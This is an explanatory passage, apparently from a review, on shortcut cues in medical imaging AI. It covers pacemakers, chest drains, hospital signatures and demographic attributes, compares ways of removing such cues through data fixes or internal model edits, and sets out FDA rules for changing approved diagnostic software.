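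Some ordinary models classified the lung images more accurately than GLMP when the training data included slides from the test hospital. GLMP's accuracy also depends heavily on which language model it uses. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.0 Flash lowered its accuracy on the Dutch images from 91% to 74%.

Telling tumour from normal tissue also suits a method based on words, because pathologists have established terms for the difference. But as de Jong and colleagues note, pathology models can detect some molecular features of a tumour that human pathologists struggle to see on a stained slide. A written description could easily omit these features, and the tumour classification tests would not show that they had been lost.

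## What if the cue also carries medical information?

Some cues, unlike a hospital's text marker, carry real information about the patient. Heart disease becomes more common with age, so a model that detects a patient's age from a radiograph has useful information about that patient's risk. A pacemaker shows that doctors have already treated the heart. Removing such a cue can help some patients and harm others, even if the edit removes only that cue.

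### A pacemaker at two hospitals

In Sourget and colleagues' example, a pacemaker raised a model's score for an enlarged heart. Removing such a cue can discard medical information. Suppose that at one hospital a quarter of patients have a pacemaker, and 60% of them have an enlarged heart, compared with 20% of the other patients. A radiograph shows a faint sign that is twice as common in enlarged hearts as in normal ones. The chance of an enlarged heart is then 75% if the patient has a pacemaker and 33% if not. A model that ignores pacemakers gives 46% in both cases, the average for all patients with this sign.

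At a second hospital, doctors implant pacemakers mostly for rhythm problems in hearts of normal size. There, 20% of patients with a pacemaker have an enlarged heart, the same rate as among patients without one.

| Patient with the faint sign | Correct probability | Model using the pacemaker | Model ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, pacemaker | 75% | 75% | 46% |
| First hospital, no pacemaker | 33% | 33% | 46% |
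| Second hospital, pacemaker | 33% | 75% | 46% |
| Second hospital, no pacemaker | 33% | 33% | 46% |

Removing the cue makes the model worse for everyone at the first hospital. At the second, it prevents a large error for patients with a pacemaker but causes a smaller one for other patients.

Whether the link between a cue and a disease is causal doesn't determine whether it will hold at the next hospital. Causal links probably hold more consistently, because biology varies less than hospital routine. Age contributes to heart disease everywhere, but its link with disease in a dataset still depends on which young and old patients a hospital X-rays. Race may affect disease indirectly, for example through socioeconomic status, and *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* notes that such effects can vary with place and time. A pacemaker doesn't cause an enlarged heart,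 but the link between them could be similar at many hospitals until treatment guidelines change.

Even a stable, causal link between the cue and the disease doesn't settle whether a model should use the cue. If the model uses a patient's age, a doctor who already knows it may count it twice, as in the hip fracture study. A model that relies on a group's average risk also tends to fail unusual members of that group, and Brown and colleagues give the examples of men with breast cancer and dark-skinned patients with melanoma.

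The case for keeping a cue is therefore strongest when its link with the disease is causal and has held at several hospitals, and the cue gives the doctor new information. Removing it is most justified when the link comes from local practice, or when the model is meant to report what the image itself shows.

### Recognising race from an image

Much of the debate about demographic cues goes back to *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), in which Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They treat race as a social category, not a biological one. On chest radiographs from hospitals outside the training data, the networks achieved an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98, although radiologists had widely assumed that the task was almost impossible.

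Gichoya and colleagues tried to explain how their networks predicted race from medical images but could not. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and the diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. The networks usually predicted race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from all of it. They could also predict it from images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. The team concluded that removing the information might be impossible.

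The result may not extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, but predicted race less accurately and not consistently across institutions. It attributes the race predictions to other characteristics that differ between racial groups. In chest radiographs, disease does not seem to explain the whole signal. When Cajas and colleagues compared CheXpert patients with matching diagnoses, an average of 3.3 out of ten detectors still flagged race, not counting the three that always raise an alarm.

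Gichoya and colleagues also wrote that diagnostic models appear to use race to produce different health outcomes. Their experiments didn't test this, because they trained the networks to predict race instead of disease.

### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

Brown and colleagues designed a test called ShorT (shortcut testing) for that missing step. They give a diagnostic network a second output that predicts age. During training, they multiply the age output's influence on the shared layers by a chosen factor. A positive factor strengthens the encoding of age, and a negative one weakens it. They trained 125 models for each experiment, using 25 factors with five random starts each.

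The study measured how well a probe could recover age from each model and how much the model's error rates varied with age. If the models use age as a shortcut, those that encode age more strongly should be less fair, meaning that their error rates vary more with age. The study ran the same test for race. In the table, a positive correlation means that models with a stronger encoding were less fair.

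| Diagnosis and attribute | Training data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, age | Original | 0.22 |
| Fluid around the lungs, age | Skewed by age | 0.67 |
| Fluid around the lungs, age | Balanced by age | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Enlarged heart, race | Original | 0.47 |
| Acne, age | Original | 0.18 (not significant) |

Changing the acne model's encoding of age did not significantly change its unfairness, even though the model had seemed an obvious case of a shortcut. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance varied by up to 53% per decade of age. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes of the unfairness, such as a condition looking different in some groups or having less reliable labels. The acne result does not rule out a shortcut, however. Its correlation of 0.18 (*p* =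 0.07) is close to the 0.22 (*p* = 0.02) that they count as evidence of a shortcut in the original lung data.

The experiments also suggest that removing age and removing race can affect accuracy differently. For the enlarged heart, some altered models were fairer than the original and just as accurate. For fluid around the lungs, weakening the encoding of age in the original data made the model slightly fairer but less accurate.

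Brown and colleagues count an attribute's effect as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving performance, and the user decides what "considerably" means. Under this definition, even a true cause of disease can act as a shortcut, for instance if the model relies so heavily on age that it neglects more direct evidence. ShorT detects whether this is happening but doesn't measure how large the effect is.

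### Fairness at the original hospital and at new ones

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) examined what happens when a model is used outside the hospital where it was trained. The researchers trained 3,456 models on radiographs from a Boston hospital, covering four diagnostic tasks. They compared ordinary training with several remedies, including DANN, which trains the network so that a second network cannot recover the demographic attribute from its activations. The main measure was the fairness gap, the difference between two groups in how often the model misses disease.

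With ordinary training, the gap for an enlarged heart was 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. DANN and a method that concentrates training on the worst-performing group could each close this gap at a similar AUROC. However, among models that classify an image as having no abnormal finding, those with smaller gaps between age groups tended to differ more in calibration across those groups (a correlation of −0.85).

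A model's fairness on the Boston data did not reliably predict its fairness on outside data. The researchers measured the correlation between the two for 16 combinations of task and attribute. In five, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on outside data, and in three more the correlation was positive but weak. The correlations ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, with age as the attribute, to −0.50 for a collapsed lung, with sex and race combined.

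One model trained at Stanford misclassified sick women and sick men as healthy at rates only 0.1 percentage points apart. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, choosing the model that encoded the demographic attribute least gave smaller average fairness gaps than choosing the model that had been fairest in Boston. Of the training methods, DANN came closest on average to the fairest model available for each outside dataset. The reported *p*-values, some below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, appear to come from comparing 1,000 resamples of the same 42 results, so they greatly overstate the certainty. Still, the finding fits the pacemaker example, in which the model that ignored the cue made the smaller error where the link had changed.

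### Later tests on foundation models

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from the embeddings of two foundation models, then trained small networks on CheXpert. They measured how often each network misclassified sick patients as healthy, using patients aged 60 to 80 as the comparison group.

For patients under 40, the gap fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with the BiomedCLIP encoder and from 13.6 to 10.1 with RAD-DINO. AUROC fell by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO. With BiomedCLIP, however, the gap for patients aged 80 and over changed from −2.7 to +3.5 points. Before the erasure, the network missed disease less often in these patients than in the comparison group, and afterward it missed disease more often. Askari and Golnari fitted the erasure on all patients, including those in the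 test set, and did not test the edited models at another hospital.

Kim and colleagues got a less encouraging result on the Boston data. Removing age, heart failure and atrial fibrillation from the embeddings lowered AUROC by 0.026 and did not narrow the gaps between age groups or between the sexes. Removing race barely changed the gap between racial groups (0.071 to 0.070), and removing the two heart conditions widened it to 0.079.

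The two studies may conflict less than they seem, because Kim and colleagues measured gaps in AUROC. Suppose a model lowers every young patient's score by the same amount because disease is rarer among the young. More sick young patients then fall below the cut-off, but the ranking of young patients stays the same, and so does the AUROC within their group. Erasing age would reduce the missed cases without affecting the AUROC gap. The studies also used different data and classifiers, so this would be at most part of the explanation.

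A model can also perform worse for some groups while relying little on the attribute that defines them. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found larger disparities in the chest radiograph model CheXzero than among radiologists. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and it also encoded race. Kim and colleagues found that removing the linearly encoded information about race from CheXzero lowered AUROC by only 0.0013, while the gap between racial groups was 0.059. They suspect that such gaps mostly reflect differences between groups in how common the findings are and how they look. Erasing race would not fix those differences, though the model could still be using race in a non-linear way.

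### Why hiding the group can cause errors

In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue against requiring that models encode no demographic attributes. If a model's activations have the same distribution in two groups, its diagnoses must too. Suppose 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have a disease. A perfect model would flag 30% and 10%, so its output would contain information about age. A model that flags both groups equally often must make mistakes, and the two groups' error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, the difference in prevalence.

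A weaker requirement is that activations match across groups only among patients with the same diagnosis. This allows prevalence to differ and makes error rates equal. But one diagnosis can cover mild and severe disease. If sick patients in one group tend to have more advanced disease, the model can meet the requirement only by representing a severe case in that group like a milder case in the other. It then represents similar patients differently because of their group, which the requirement was supposed to prevent. Petersen and colleagues point out that developers can pursue equal error rates directly, without forcing activations to match.

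### Making reliance depend on the context

A less drastic option is to block reliance on the cue only in some circumstances. One way is to decide separately for each diagnosis, as in the targeted version of RR-ClArC. Pahde and colleagues can also score how much a cue contributes to each diagnosis, which helps to find cues that are spurious for one and valid for another. For example, a pacemaker on a radiograph is the right evidence for the label "support device", but the same model should not use it to estimate the size of the heart.

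Tian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Diagnosis*, instead separate two routes by which an attribute such as sex can affect a diagnosis. Sex can change the risk of the disease, which then shows in the image, or it can change the image in ways unrelated to the disease. They try to block only the second route by reducing

*I*(*S*; *Ŷ* | *Y*)

where *S* is the attribute, *Ŷ* the model's diagnosis and *Y* the true one. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is zero when knowing the attribute says nothing more about the model's diagnosis once the true diagnosis is known.

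To reduce it, they train one network to make small changes to the image and another to guess the attribute from the changed image and the true diagnosis. The first network learns to keep the second from guessing correctly while keeping the diagnosis accurate. They don't change the diagnostic model. On CheXpert, the measure fell from 0.0112 to 0.0012, while accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.8%. But the original model's AUROC was only 0.66, so the experiment can't show how much performance a good model would lose. If the method worked perfectly, it would also make treatment equal within each diagnosis, so Petersen and colleagues' objection about severity would apply.

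*AI alignment in medical imaging* (2026) discusses a different standard, counterfactual fairness, under which a patient's result should stay the same if only the demographic attribute were different. Petersen and colleagues doubt that this standard has a clear meaning for medical images. Birth sex affects a radiograph in many ways, and someone would have to choose which of these effects to change in the imagined patient.

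For attributes that do cause disease, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* recommends matching the model's reliance to the true causal effect instead of reducing it to zero. A developer could adapt the penalty described earlier to do this:

diagnosis error + λ × (∇*s*(*a*)·*v* − *τ*)²

Here *τ* is the slope the score should have along the attribute's direction. *τ* is hard to find because the training data mix the attribute's causal effect with local patterns. It would be simpler to erase age from the activations as far as possible and supply the recorded age separately. Each hospital could then adjust the weight on age using data from its own patients.

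### Who decides what is spurious

A cue can be spurious for one purpose and useful for another. In the binge-drinking model that Rane and colleagues examined, sex was a shortcut because the researchers were looking for signs of drinking in the brain. Someone who only wanted to predict who drinks heavily could reasonably use sex as a predictor.

Pahde and colleagues suggest that developers and medical experts should ideally judge suspicious cues together. The Boston study leaves it to those who deploy the model to decide whether demographic attributes may serve as proxies for causes of disease. Brown and colleagues recommend consulting subject experts and patient groups before choosing a measure of fairness.

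These proposals are compatible if each party answers the part it knows about. Doctors can explain why a pacemaker or a drain appears on an image, but only data from the receiving hospital can show whether its link with the disease is the same there. How much accuracy to give up for smaller gaps between groups is a question of values in which patients have a direct stake. A language model that rates cues, as in Fel and colleagues' experiment, can suggest which ones to discuss, but it would rate a pacemaker the same for both hospitals in the example above, even though the right answers differ.

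## How do internal edits compare with fixing the data?

Once developers and doctors agree that a model should ignore a cue, they can change its training data instead of editing its internals. The main options are to rebalance the images, remove the cue from them, generate new images or collect more from other hospitals.

### Rebalancing and reweighting

The thousand radiographs described earlier include 450 of collapsed lungs with a drain, 450 with neither, 50 of collapsed lungs without a drain, and 50 with a drain but no collapsed lung. A developer can discard images until every group has 50, or show the model each image from the two smaller groups nine times as often. Either way, half the images with a drain show a collapsed lung, so the drain no longer predicts the label. Discarding images loses 800 of the 1,000, while repeating them may lead the model to memorise the 50 patients with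 a collapsed lung and no drain.

Reweighting has the same aim but multiplies the error on each exception, in this case by nine. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead minimises the error on whichever group the model does worst on. Both methods need a label for the cue on every training image.

Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no cue labels on the training images. It trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. A first model that looked only at the drain would get exactly the 100 exceptions wrong. Developers still need cue labels on a validation set to choose JTT's settings (*Peel, Don't Whack*, 2026).

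As noted earlier, none of these methods can handle perfect confounding on its own.

### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko (2022) introduced in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, needs far fewer labels. The developer freezes the trained network and fits a new last layer on a small set of images in which the cue doesn't predict the disease. This takes minutes on one graphics processor. Like some internal edits, DFR changes the model's weights, but the developer doesn't have to locate the cue inside the model because the balanced images determine the new weights.

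In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried DFR on the ISIC skin images, some of which contain coloured patches. No malignant image had a patch, so they pasted patches into some of the malignant images. They then refitted the last layer of a ResNet50 on 60 images from each group.

| Group | Accuracy before DFR | Accuracy after DFR |
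|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The lowest accuracy in any group rose from 64.4% to 77.7%, but much of this gain may be unrelated to patches. The original training data had more than seven benign images for each malignant one, while the new last layer was trained on equal numbers. That change alone would make the model classify more lesions as malignant, which fits the results for lesions without a patch, where accuracy rose for malignant lesions and fell for benign ones.

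The last row is suspicious because, after DFR, the model recognised malignant lesions more reliably with a patch beside them than without one. All the patches on malignant images were pasted in, whereas those on benign images were original. The new layer may have learned to recognise traces of pasting, a new shortcut that would also improve the test results.

Le and colleagues also found that the new layer gave zero weight to 96% of the neurons, including some that responded mainly to patches. But it kept others that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. DFR can only scale the whole output of such a neuron, so it has the same difficulty with these neurons as switching them off by hand.

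The last layer may also lack information the model needs. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard useful features before the last layer. They retrained a classifier on features selected from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### Cropping, masking and inpainting

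If a cue sits in one place, a developer can crop it out or cover it. This works even under perfect confounding, provided that nothing else in the image reveals the same information. With hospital signatures, other parts of the image usually do reveal it. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on small squares from the centre of chest radiographs. Given 8 × 8 pixels, a network could tell with 99.6% accuracy whether an image came from one of two American datasets or one of two others. It could identify the exact dataset 73% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

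(The pairs were MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert against NIH and PadChest.)

A mask can also create a new cue. In the glaucoma experiment by Sourget and colleagues, the size of the visible area revealed the diagnosis. Inpainting makes this less likely by filling the masked area with plausible pixels.

In 2021, Nauta and colleagues used inpainting to remove the coloured patches from their skin images. They trained an inpainting network on images without patches, so it would learn to produce only skin. They enlarged existing outlines of the patches, because the network might restore a patch if some of its pixels remained visible. Then they retrained the classifier on the cleaned images.

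The retrained classifier no longer needed patches to recognise benign lesions. When the researchers painted over the patches in benign test images, its specificity fell only from 0.999 to 0.993, while the original classifier's fell to 0.788. Performance on the full test set changed little, with sensitivity going from 0.902 to 0.868 and specificity from 0.750 to 0.775. However, as described earlier, pasted patches still affected the retrained classifier's predictions.

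Only benign training images contained inpainted skin, so Nauta and colleagues considered whether the retrained classifier might learn to treat it as a sign of a benign lesion. They found little evidence of this, but their control test gives some reason for concern. When they inpainted random areas of images without patches, the original classifier's sensitivity fell by 3 points and its specificity rose by 2, while the retrained classifier's sensitivity fell by 7.5 points and its specificity rose by 4.6. These larger changes are what one would expect if the retrained classifier had learned a weak link between inpainting and benign lesions. The researchers suggest also inpainting random areas during training, which would take little extra work.

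### Adding and removing cues with an image generator

A pacemaker or a drain overlaps the anatomy, so it is harder to paint over than a patch at the edge of a photograph. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The method adds noise to a radiograph and has the model reconstruct it. At each step, a classifier that detects pacemakers steers the result towards "no pacemaker", while a penalty keeps it close to the original. The method also computes a mask that confines the changes to a small region. The same procedure can add a pacemaker.

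They tested it on models whose reliance on the cue they could control. In the training sets, 100%, 75% or 50% of the images with the disease also had the cue, and at 50% the cue did not predict the disease. The table shows the average absolute change in predicted probability when they added or removed the cue.

| Disease and cue | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
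| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant lesion, ruler | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The method ranks the models correctly, but the last column shouldn't be read as reliance. In the models trained on balanced data, rises and falls almost cancelled out, so most of the 0.12 for pacemakers is probably a side effect of editing the image.

Drains were the hardest cue to edit. The edits moved the drain detector's confidence by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.76 for the pacemaker detector. In the most biased model, adding a drain raised the score for a collapsed lung by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. The generator may often have left part of the drain behind.

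Weng and colleagues built the method to detect shortcuts. They suggest adding the edited images to the training data, but did not try it. They also warn that a generator trained on biased data can change the disease along with the cue. To limit this, they trained the detectors for medical cues only on patients with the disease. Speed is less of an obstacle than it used to be, since their method edited 1,000 face photographs in 46 minutes, while the method they started from took 12 hours.

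#### Training on edited radiographs

Cooke and colleagues trained on edited images. Their tool, RoentMod, adds a disease to a radiograph from a short text prompt. Before training, a radiologist with eight years of experience and a resident with four each examined 400 edited images without knowing the prompts. They judged 93% of the images realistic, and for six findings they saw the requested disease in 89% to 99% of cases. Emphysema and lung nodules appeared in only 76% and 70% of cases, so the researchers dropped them. The readers saw no real radiographs for comparison, which Cooke and colleagues acknowledge may have made the results look better.

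They then trained a network on 65,315 real NIH radiographs and 136,000 synthetic ones. Each synthetic image was edited to add one finding to an otherwise normal chest, which was meant to break the correlation between diseases. Because readers had sometimes seen other findings in the edited images, they labeled those findings with probabilities based on how often the readers had seen them.

AUROC on held-out NIH images was higher for all six findings, by 0.03 to 0.19, than with an existing network trained on NIH images alone. On the Spanish PadChest images, it was 0.01 to 0.03 higher for four findings, 0.11 higher for hernia, and 0.01 lower for lung masses. Scores for findings that the edits had not added also shifted much less than in the other models.

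These gains may not all come from removing shortcuts. On NIH images, the largest were for fluid in the lungs (0.4% of the real images) and hernia (0.3%), and RoentMod supplied thousands of extra examples of each. Training a network on the same real images plus synthetic ones that preserve the usual links between diseases would separate the effect of extra examples from that of removing shortcuts. The foundation model Ark+, which was trained on far more real data, still did better on five of the six findings in PadChest.

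Training on single findings also created what Cooke and colleagues call a "reverse" shortcut, in which the network tends to underestimate one disease when another is present. They suggest generating images with several diseases at once.

### Adding another hospital

Collecting data from a second hospital adds real patients and requires no editing, but it can also introduce a new shortcut. The second hospital's images have their own signature, which a model can use to predict the disease if it is more common at one hospital than the other, as in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues.

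Compton and colleagues tested this with four large chest radiograph datasets and nine labels. For each combination, they trained one network on data from a single hospital and another on data from two hospitals, then tested both on patients from the two hospitals. They divided the patients into four groups by hospital and disease status and measured accuracy in the worst-performing group. Adding the second hospital lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (43%), although the added images came from one of the test hospitals. When they kept the total number of images fixed, the share was 51%.

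In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whose hospital pointed to the right answer and fell for the others, as a hospital shortcut would cause. The damage tended to be greater when the disease was rarer at the added hospital. The cut-off could explain part of the damage, since training on more healthy patients lowers a model's scores overall. The accuracies were low to begin with. The median for pneumonia was 0.16, so the typical network misclassified most of the patients in its worst group.

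Compton and colleagues balanced the data by discarding healthy patients from the hospital where the disease was rarer until it was equally common at both. In the 47 cases where adding a second hospital had hurt performance, balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 but beat training on a single hospital in only 33. In the 61 cases where adding a hospital had done no harm, balancing lowered performance in 26, probably because it threw away data.

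In theory, balancing can also fail because recognising the laboratory can still improve a model's predictions. In the earlier example, where one laboratory's staining adds 5 units to every patch, a model predicts better if it recognises that laboratory and subtracts the 5 units, even if both laboratories have the same share of tumours. It then relies on the laboratory's signature and could make errors at a third laboratory. In pathology, scanning the same slide on several machines avoids differences between patients, but repeat scans like these are rarely possible for radiographs.

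### Rebalancing against separating the cue inside the model

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared rebalancing with methods that act on the model's internal representation during training, and tried both together. They used three datasets with one cue each:

- handwritten digits, with the thickness of the line as the cue
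- CheXpert radiographs with or without fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the cue
- retinal scans with or without drusen (deposits under the retina), with an artificial noise filter as the cue

The cue matched the label in 95% of training images but only 5% of images in the hardest test set.

One of the internal methods is adversarial, like DANN in the Boston study. The network learns to keep a second classifier from predicting the cue by minimising

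diagnosis error − λ × cue error

The other methods split the activation into two parts, *z*₁ for the disease and *z*₂ for the cue, and minimise

average error on disease and cue + λ × *D*(*z*₁, *z*₂)

where *D* measures how strongly the parts depend on each other. Müller and Berens tried three measures: distance correlation, mutual information (estimated by an additional network) and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

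The table gives AUROC on the reversed test sets and training time in minutes. It also shows how accurately a simple classifier could identify the cue from the part of the activation used for the diagnosis, where 50% is chance.

| Training | AUROC, chest | AUROC, retina | Cue readable, chest | Cue readable, retina | Minutes, chest / retina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 84% | 6 / 5 |
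| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 80% | 2 / 6 |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 76% | 19 / 11 |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% | 65% | 8 / 12 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 77% | 14 / 11 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 55% | 3 / 10 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 53% | 52 / 76 |
| Mutual information, rebalanced | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% | 54% | 23 / 63 |
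| MMD | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 88% | 5 / 9 |
| MMD, rebalanced | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% | 96% | 1 / 7 |

On the chest radiographs, which had the only naturally occurring cue among the medical datasets, rebalancing accounted for almost all of the improvement. The best combination scored 0.01 higher than rebalancing alone, well within the variation between training runs. On the retinal scans, adding distance correlation to rebalancing raised AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98 and made the results much more consistent. Results on the digits were similar, but the difference was smaller (0.97 for rebalancing and 0.98 for the combination).

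The readability columns give another example of a network encoding a feature without relying on it. With MMD and rebalancing, the noise filter was readable with 96% accuracy. The filter was less readable with rebalancing alone, yet the network did slightly worse. Müller and Berens suggest that MMD separates the parts poorly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that MMD doesn't measure independence. It is zero whenever *z*₁ and *z*₂ have the same distribution, even if one is an exact copy of the other.

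The benefit depended on how strongly the cue correlated with the label. For the digits, no method helped much until the cue matched the label in more than 85% of images. At 98%, the best methods gained 0.25 to 0.30 on the digits and up to 0.50 on the retinal scans.

At 100%, none of these methods would have a sound basis. For example, the two parts of the activation would have to predict identical labels, so they could not be independent.

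The benchmark tests only methods that train a network from the start, with full access to the data and a cue label for every image. Its results support rebalancing when exceptions exist, but it leaves out edits to finished models, which make internal methods attractive in practice. It therefore can't show whether a projection or a muted feature would have done as well.

### Direct comparisons with edits to a finished model

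Delzer and Bender come closest to comparing internal edits with fixing the data. They corrected already biased models with two internal edits, projection (P-ClArC) and a penalty along a direction (RR-ClArC), and with DFR, Group DRO and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). Their datasets were small and had very few examples that broke the link between shortcut and label. The explanation-based methods, which include both internal edits, generally beat DFR and Group DRO.

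The most consistent method was CFKD, which changes the data, so the comparison isn't a simple win for internal edits. CFKD generates altered images that would change the model's decision and adds them to the training set. It was also the only method that didn't require group labels. For the others, Delzer and Bender tried both true labels and labels from SpRAy, the clustering technique described earlier, which worked poorly for complex cues and very small groups. The validation data also had too few exceptions to choose settings reliably for either kind of fix.

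In Ahsan and colleagues' skin experiment, muting sparse autoencoder features beat DFR when labels were scarce, but DFR overtook it on one of the two networks as labels increased. In Fel and colleagues' chest-drain experiment, penalties performed about as well as balanced training data, but there were too few patients to rank the two.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* also compares methods on a fully trained network that detects collapsed lungs. The overall score is the harmonic mean of two AUROCs, one for patients whose drain status points to the right diagnosis and one for patients whose drain status points to the wrong one. Ordinary training scored 0.37 and DFR scored 0.56. Adjusting the original network's scores by drain status, as described earlier, reached 0.73. The original network therefore still contained useful information about the disease that DFR did not fully recover.

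### Labels, access and side effects

The choice often depends on what a developer has. Without the original training data, a hospital can't use most of the data-based fixes.

| Remedy | Information about the cue | Data and training | Under perfect confounding | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing or reweighting | Labels for all training images, or for a validation set (JTT) | Full dataset, full retraining | Fails | Lost or repeated images |
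| DFR | Labels for a small balanced set | Small set, minutes of training | Needs exceptions from elsewhere | Mixed neurons keep the cue |
| Masking or inpainting | Outline in every affected image | Full dataset, full retraining | Works if no trace remains | Filled area becomes a cue |
| Synthetic images | Labels or prompts to steer a generator | Full dataset, a generator, full retraining | Possible if the generator separates cue and disease | Errors of the generator |
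| Another hospital | None, but disease labels for the new images | Full dataset, full retraining | Helps only if the new data include exceptions | A new hospital signature |
| Projection or muting | Labels for a small set, ideally balanced | Small set, little or no retraining | Possible with a direction estimated elsewhere | Lost signs of disease |
| Penalty along a direction | Labels for a small set, ideally balanced | Training images, partial retraining | Possible with a direction estimated elsewhere | Some loss on clean images |

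RoentMod needs less than two seconds per image on a consumer graphics card, so 160,000 image edits take under four days. A hospital may need much longer to find 60 patients with a rare combination of disease and cue. Editing a model's internals requires fewer of these patients, but testing the result still requires patients from every group.

Neither approach deals well with shortcuts that nobody has noticed. Most fixes, internal or data-based, target one known cue, and removing it can make the model rely more on another. For example, a model that can no longer use a laterality marker may use the position of the shoulders instead. *Peel, Don't Whack* cites earlier work on this "Whac-a-Mole" effect. However, CFKD doesn't require anyone to label the cue in advance, and data from another hospital may happen to break an unsuspected link between a cue and the diagnosis.

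None of the studies described here compares inpainting or diffusion-edited images with a projection or a penalty on the same medical model, and none compares an internal edit with adding training data from a second hospital. For chest drains, the most informative experiment would use the same labelled images and the same amount of tuning for each method, then test the models at an outside hospital on patients with untreated collapsed lungs.

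## What must be shown before an edited model can be used on patients?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company can sell diagnostic software in the United States. Independent certifiers called notified bodies assess most diagnostic software in the European Union. None of the main rules they apply mentions editing a model's activations or internal features, so a developer has to work out how the general rules on software changes apply to an edit and which tests would show that the edit worked.

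### Changing a device in the United States

Most AI diagnostic software reaches the American market through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Federal regulations require a new 510(k) when a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change to its intended use. The threshold is lower for the riskiest devices, which need a fuller review called premarket approval. Any change that affects their safety or effectiveness generally requires a supplement. Both rules depend on a change's effect, so editing even a few weights can require a new submission.

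The FDA can also authorise changes in advance. The manufacturer describes them in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. Changes that follow the plan then need no new submission. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022, and the FDA explained how to use it in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts:

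- a description of each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version, with the criteria for passing fixed beforehand
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together

The FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing its software include only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the software checks the position of feeding tubes on chest radiographs. The plan covers retraining to raise sensitivity and support for more X-ray machines, so the manufacturer can make both changes if the tests meet the criteria. The manufacturer then uses the same images to teach the model to detect collapsed lungs, which requires a new submission because the plan did not include that change.

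The manufacturer also has to follow the protocol, because departing from a plan generally makes the device illegal to sell. In another example, a company retrains its model as planned but has to determine the correct answers by a method other than the one in the protocol. It needs a new submission even though the FDA had authorised the change itself.

The guidance is not binding, but its advice on test data is relevant to any edit. The FDA recommends that test data be independent of the development data and generally come from several other sites. It also recommends that manufacturers consider which high-risk subgroups and known difficult cases to test separately, and gives acquisition protocols as an example of a subgroup. Patients with a collapsed lung and no drain would be a reasonable difficult case to test, although the FDA does not mention drains or shortcuts.

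In January 2025, the FDA drafted a broader document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which would extend advice on bias, subgroups and test data to the whole life of a device. It appears to still be a draft. The FDA put the final version on its fiscal 2026 B-list of guidance to publish if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October 2026 that AI guidance was among the priorities for fiscal 2027. Even a final version would contain recommendations, not legal requirements.

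### European law and its timetable

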